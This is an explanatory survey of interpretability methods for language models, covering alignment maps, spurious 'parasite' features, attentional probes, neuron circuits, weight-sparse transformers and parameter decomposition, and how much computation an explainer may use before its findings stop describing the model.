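Real models meet these conditions closely enough for the effect to appear. The team used rotations followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Qwen2-1.5B, using this map to swap the subject's gender at the best layer made the verb form assigned to the new gender about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was roughly 13 for the rotation and 12 for the more flexible map, so researchers can't assume that rotations are safe in practice.

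### Carrying the one

It is implausible that gender controls verb number, but the same method also found a feature that sounds reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models have such a "carry" variable. If they do, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

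Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers more than 99% of such problems correctly. The slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20. One could easily have concluded that the model has a carry variable and that finding it required the extra flexibility.

Three further results count against this. Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of pairs of final digits require a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should make far more mistakes. The small drop shows that the model can add without this subspace, but it is not conclusive, because other components may have compensated or the model may store the carry in several places.

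They also moved prompts to many points in the subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Replacing both coordinates with those of a problem from the other group would therefore leave the answer unchanged, while replacing only the learned coordinate changes it. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

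In the most convincing test, the team trained new maps for each number from 1 to 9, in which swapping the carry should raise or lower the answer by that number instead of 10. No sensible method of addition has such steps, yet every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. The maps could evidently attach the carry signal to whatever change in the answer the researchers asked for. The success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model carries in this way, though the model could still have a carry variable stored in some other form.

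*Parasite Features* does not fully define when two directions are unrelated. It gives conditions that should normally be enough, such as the two directions tracking properties that have no connection in the training data. This condition clearly holds for gender and verb number, but less clearly for carrying and addition, where the argument depends on the experiments.

### Does a contrived match count as running the algorithm?

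Philosophers had a similar dispute long before anyone trained alignment maps. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states preserves the steps from one state to the next. He later objected in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, by this standard, every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states, which one can label with the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that matches the structure of the word processor WordStar.

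A common reply is that the rock's labels only describe what happened. They don't say what the rock would have done with a different input or from a different state. As Geiger and colleagues explain, David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the program. They use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. For every permitted intervention i on the network, running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm:

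τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

The theorem about alignment maps shows that this requirement is not enough if τ can be any mapping. The lookup table passes the test on every swap, including swaps that never happen in an ordinary run. This result is more limited than Putnam's and would not apply to a rock, since the network must already solve the task and the map must respect the order of its layers. But an unrestricted mapping still rules out almost none of the algorithms for a given task.

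Geiger and colleagues accept some odd mappings as valid, because under their definitions any invertible change of variables preserves a system's causal structure. Their example is a circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first two of four inputs match. D₂ holds the final answer, which the circuit copies to its output, so D₁ has no effect on the output. Suppose D₂ is replaced with B, which is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 exactly when D₁ equals B, so D₁ does affect it. Changing D₁ while holding B fixed means changing D₂ as well, just as holding n − 2g fixed meant changing n.

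Both descriptions of the circuit correctly predict the result of each intervention, as do 2a + b and 2a + ac for the two-bit network. They differ only in what counts as changing one variable and leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose limits on mappings may lead researchers to credit a system with too many representations, and argue that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach the problem. On this view, a network may implement an algorithm under a contrived mapping, but the mapping explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases.

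This is a good answer to the lookup table. A researcher must already know the required output for every combination of inputs to build the table, so the table can't predict anything new. The random Pythia model failed on unseen names for a similar reason.

However, it is a weaker answer to the other cases. The map (a, ab) is a short formula that works for every input, and the gender maps worked on sentences outside their training data. *Parasite Features* includes an even harder test, in which Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B to make the topic of a review control its sentiment. Swapping a food for a form of entertainment should make the model call the review positive, regardless of its adjectives. The test used nouns and adjectives absent from training, and swaps still made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

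A mapping that generalises to new inputs therefore hasn't just memorised its examples, but it may still join unrelated directions. We can rule this out only if the explanation also predicts the results of other interventions, such as removing the subspace or replacing all of it. The supposed carry variable failed these tests. Choosing between 2a + b and 2a + ac is harder, because no intervention on the four natural activations distinguishes them. The only reason to prefer 2a + b is that the network has weights for a and b but nothing that multiplies a by c.

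### Control tasks for interventions

Researchers can also measure how well a map performs when the network lacks the mechanism it is meant to find. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. In the real task, swapping a subject's gender should change "he" to "she". In the control task, the same swap should change one arbitrary word to another. The model has no mechanism that connects gender to those words, so any success must come from training the map. Subtracting the control score from the real task's score gives a causal version of selectivity.

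The carry experiment works as a control of this kind. A swap that changes the answer by 3 succeeds at least 96.6% of the time, so the carry feature's selectivity is at most 3.4 points. As with probes, low selectivity doesn't prove the feature is spurious.

High selectivity can also mislead. A model may have a direction that switches verbs between singular and plural but none that switches between two arbitrary words. A map that falsely links the subject's gender to verb number would then do well on its intended task and badly on a control that uses arbitrary words, so it would look selective. A better control for this error keeps the real outputs and changes the input property. For example, a researcher who has found a feature through which the subject's number seems to control the verb could train the same kind of map to make the subject's gender control it. If the two maps do equally well,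 the first result is not good evidence that the network links the subject's number to the verb.

Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity, and that alignment maps now raise the same question. They recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no alternative to balancing the map's IIA against its complexity. A researcher could, for example, plot IIA against the number of layers in the map, as Pimentel and colleagues plotted the accuracy of probes against their complexity. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, such a plot separates the trained network, which even simple maps can align, from the random one, which needs a complex map. It would not have flagged the gender feature, because the map that found it was linear.

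## How closely should an explainer's operations match the model's?

A researcher who plots an explainer's accuracy against its complexity must still decide how much complexity to allow. Pimentel and colleagues base this limit on the network. Under their architectural bottleneck principle, a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activation. In terms of V-information, V then contains every function that the component could compute with some choice of weights.

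Two older rules for probes become special cases of matching the probe to the component that reads the activation. A language model's final layer is a linear map followed by a softmax, so a probe for that layer should be linear. If a component can extract everything the activation encodes, its probe should be able to as well, and the probe then measures the total information.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

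Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to dependency trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Only attention heads give a transformer access to several tokens at once, so they built an *attentional probe* that scores pairs of words as a head does:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the activations of two words, and K and Q are matrices the same size as those in the real network. As in a real head, a softmax turns each word's scores into weights. The network stays frozen, and training starts from random values of K and Q.

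The probe treats the weight from word i to word j as the chance that i depends on j. It multiplies the weights along a tree, then divides by the total for all possible trees. Suppose it gives these weights for "Birds sing", where the root is an extra position for the top of the tree:

| Word | Weight on the other word | Weight on the root |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| sing | 0.6 | 0.4 |

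In the correct tree, "Birds" depends on "sing" and "sing" on the root, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The only other tree gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probe's probability for the correct tree is therefore 0.28/0.46, or about 61%.

Using a deep network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted most of this from three pretrained models:

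| Model | Most informative layer | Bits extracted | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe could not extract most of the tree from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, so training must have made the tree easier for a head to extract. A more constrained probe, which used the same matrix for K and Q, extracted only about 23 bits. With one matrix, the score for "Birds depends on sing" always equals the score for "sing depends on Birds". Real heads do not have this restriction, so earlier probes of this kind underestimated what a head could extract.

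Even the attentional probe involves an operation that no attention head performs, because the calculation that produces its score excludes loops. In the example, each word's largest weight is on the other, so the head's weights alone would give a loop in which each word depends on the other. The calculation rules this out because a loop isn't a tree. This rule can't account for the main result, since the untrained network's activations went through the same calculation, but it shows how easily researchers can add an operation to an explainer when they turn its output into a score.

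Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights from BERT's own trained heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced attention weights that strongly resembled dependency trees. The 28 bits are an estimate of the most that one head could use with suitable matrices, which is nearly all of the tree, but BERT's trained heads may use far less.

BERT may still use syntax. Several heads may track it together, with each following a few kinds of grammatical relation. A head could also use the tree to find the subject of a sentence and attend to it from every word, in which case its weights would depend on syntax without looking like a tree.

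### Which component reads the activation?

The principle requires a researcher to choose which component the probe should match, but every later layer of a transformer can read an activation from the residual stream. A probe matched to one head may miss a property that the next two layers could extract together, while a probe matched to all the remaining layers can compute so much that its success shows little more than that the activation encodes the property.

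Trying several components seems better than looking for the right one. A property that one head can extract is available immediately. If extraction takes five layers, the network would still have to do a lot of computation to use the property, and a researcher could look for that computation in those layers. Large probes also need more training data, so one may fail only because the researcher could not find good weights.

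### Circuits made of the network's own neurons

Another approach uses the network's own neurons instead of learning new units. A *circuit* is a set of a network's parts that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers have often built circuits from SAE latents or transcoders because they expected individual neurons to be too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

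They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the output, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The share of the behaviour that a circuit C preserves is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit averaged. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for ∅ and 3.8 for the circuit, the share is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also averaged the circuit itself and kept everything else, in which case a good circuit should leave a share close to zero. About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, and SAE circuits needed about as many units.

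Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse by using the MLP's output, which is a linear mixture of the neurons. Circuits built from the entries of that output were about 100 times larger. The neurons themselves are a more natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

SAE latents still had a small advantage when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients for the ranking. The advantage disappeared when they switched to a method that treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants on a given input. This simplified network has different operations from the original, but they used it only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. The ranking needed one backward pass instead of ten, and they had no explainer to train and no reconstruction error.

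The resulting circuits can be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues manually picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in line with their labels, but intervening on the "state" group did not change it. Language models had written the neurons' descriptions, so an expressive explainer still helped label the neurons, though it had not created them.

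The network's own units may not be the right ones for an explanation. If the network spreads a feature over many neurons, a neuron circuit will describe it as many separate pieces. The connections between neurons add further complexity, and a circuit that kept just over 80% of the agreement behaviour needed about 100,000 of them.

### Models built to be easier to explain

Researchers can also train a network so that its parts are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

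To find a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do a task when every other node was fixed at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another's activation shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

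A circuit for counting nested brackets gave stronger evidence. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

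Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. But each bridge is effectively a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it is again unclear what the explainer adds.

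In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) imposed a different constraint by placing a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output of Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens. The score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The training labels came from a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

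The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance stayed roughly constant as models grew.

In Steerling-8B, the explainer matches the network at the last step because the concept layer is part of the network. If the concept "legal language" contributes 1.2 to a word's score, that number is exact. But an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is, and the sum of the concepts' contributions doesn't explain that computation. A concept's label may also be too narrow or too broad for what the concept does.

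### Why shared operations are not enough

Circuits from weight-sparse models contain only the network's own parts and weights, but they can still misdescribe the network. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three units, which are a, b and −b, so the total is always a. If a researcher deletes the units for a and −b, the remaining circuit outputs b, a variable that never affects the complete network's output.

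A replication of Gao and colleagues' work on models trained on simple stories found circuits with this kind of problem. In the ordinary task, the model read a sentence about a named person and had to continue it with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough to do this well. The researchers then invented a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that did this task with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule.

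Circuits for sensible tasks could be wrong too. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it had kept only value nodes that responded to names. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes.

Another experiment tested how pruned circuits generalise. In a sentence such as "when Peter was at the shop, Rita urged", the next word should be "him". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the complete model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, so they must have used a different rule from the complete model.

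These experiments replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller, and perhaps less faithful, circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Normalisation also helped the circuits by enlarging the weak signals left after pruning. The results are therefore evidence against this way of finding circuits, not against training sparse models. Gao and colleagues themselves call replacement with averages an imperfect test of faithfulness.

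Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small and used a different selection method to find circuits for four tasks. On two of these tasks, removing the circuit barely reduced the model's preference for correct answers, or even increased it. The selected parts may have been enough to do the task, but they weren't necessary.

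### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* splits the network's weights into parts and requires that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This is stricter than finding one circuit that works. The false circuit for b fails this test because restoring the −b unit changes its output from b to 0.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this method to a complete small language model. They write each weight matrix as

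W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part in the sum reads the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum equal the original weights, and training keeps it small. A second network, the selector, gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the part by a number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1 and the output should not change.

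This requirement excludes lookup tables. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, so its output equals its input. A false decomposition could have part A with weight 1 for the input 1, part B with weight 1 for the input 2, and a leftover part C with weight −1. The parts add up to the original weight. The table shows what happens on the input 1, where only A is supposedly important:

| Parts switched on | Total weight | Output | Correct? |
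|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A and half of B | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | No |

Testing A alone would not have revealed the problem, so Bushnaq and colleagues train with random combinations and with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 parts, about 205 of them at each token position. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random removals and to 2.94 with only the parts of nonzero importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these parts leave out a noticeable amount of its ability.

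The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used almost every latent they were given. Parts can also span several attention heads. One pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. A researcher who studied each head separately could easily miss this pattern.

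Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders can implement computations that the original architecture cannot, while any combination of the parts in their own method is a possible set of weights for that architecture. The second claim is true for a single input, but the selector chooses a different combination for each input. The selector is a transformer that reads activations from all layers and from later tokens, so it can use information that the layer under study never receives. The removal tests limit what the selector can do, but they don't make it as simple as the layer.

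Those tests are also incomplete. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect robustness is the right goal, because such a search can exploit random noise in parts that otherwise hardly matter. They do not yet know how much robustness is enough.

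A more convincing test is to predict the effect of a change that the decomposition was not trained for. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs. The model completed "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found two pairs of parts that seemed specific to these completions and swapped the directions in which the parts write. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions for most other tokens barely changed.

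The swap supports the claim about what these parts read and write much better than a low reconstruction error would. But this is an easy case, because the completions are short memorised sequences and the model is about the size of GPT-2 Small. The method could also miss duplicate mechanisms, since one may be enough to reproduce the output. On a larger task, predicting CSS code, the targeted method needed about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition.

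Yan and colleagues use a method without a selector. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros, and leave the network's nonlinear functions unchanged. For single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, this matched the accuracy of trained replacements while using less than 1% as much data, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections.

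Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small caused errors to accumulate, and the loss reached 3.90. Further training on text reduced it to 3.44, about the same as for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch on roughly 140 times as many tokens. But this training rewarded predicting the next word, not matching GPT-2, so the network may have reached the lower loss partly by computing differently from GPT-2.

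Anyone decomposing a weight matrix also has to choose among many correct ways to divide it. Consider a layer that copies (a, b) unchanged. One can split it into a part that copies a and a part that copies b, or into a part that outputs ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) and a part that outputs ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). Both pairs add up to (a, b) and use only linear maps. Yan and colleagues likewise built two exact factorisations of the same GPT-2 matrix, and both needed larger circuits than their sparse factorisation did. Small circuits are convenient, but they don't show that the network is organised according to the division that produced them. Evidence for one division has to come from how the rest of the network uses the parts.

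### The purpose sets the limit

How much an explainer may compute depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Ivanova and colleagues recommend different designs for different goals:

| Question | Suitable explainer |
|---|---|
| Can the property be predicted from the activation? | A probe of any complexity |
| Can later components easily extract it? | A probe that imitates those components |
| Does the activation store it in a particular form, such as along a line? | A probe limited to that form |
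| Which of two sets of features accounts better for the activation? | A model that predicts the activation from the features |
| Which activations should an intervention change? | A probe of any complexity, followed by the intervention |

The fourth question is how well a set of features predicts the activation, which reverses the usual direction of decoding a property from the activation. A decoder can succeed by finding a tiny trace of a property, while a model that predicts the activation has to account for most of its variation to do well. Its predictions may still be better with a larger set of features simply because that set contains more information.

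A detector can rely on features that the network does not use. Suppose the product ab in the two-bit network indicates that a request is fraudulent. A probe that multiplies a and b can detect the fraud perfectly even though the network never computes ab. A detector's value depends on its accuracy on new requests, including ones designed to evade it. An unused feature may be less dependable over time, because further training could remove it without harming the network's performance.

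The requirement is stricter when the detector is supposed to show something about the model itself. A probe that recovers the text of a conversation and computes from it whether the answer is false may work well as a fact-checker, but it would not show whether the model represented the answer as false. It also would not distinguish two models that gave the same answer for different reasons. The detector has to respond to a difference in the model's state that can't be inferred from the text.

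Claims about mechanism have to meet the strictest standard. If an explainer with the next layer's architecture can extract ab, then the layer could also extract ab with suitable weights. That alone doesn't show that the layer's trained weights compute ab or that the network uses the result.

This standard applies to the explanation, not to every tool used to find it. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with a simplified network, and Vigouroux and Sharkey found their parts using a selector that the model doesn't contain. Neither tool needs to resemble the model if the final claim mentions only operations that the model performs and the researcher tests it on the model itself.
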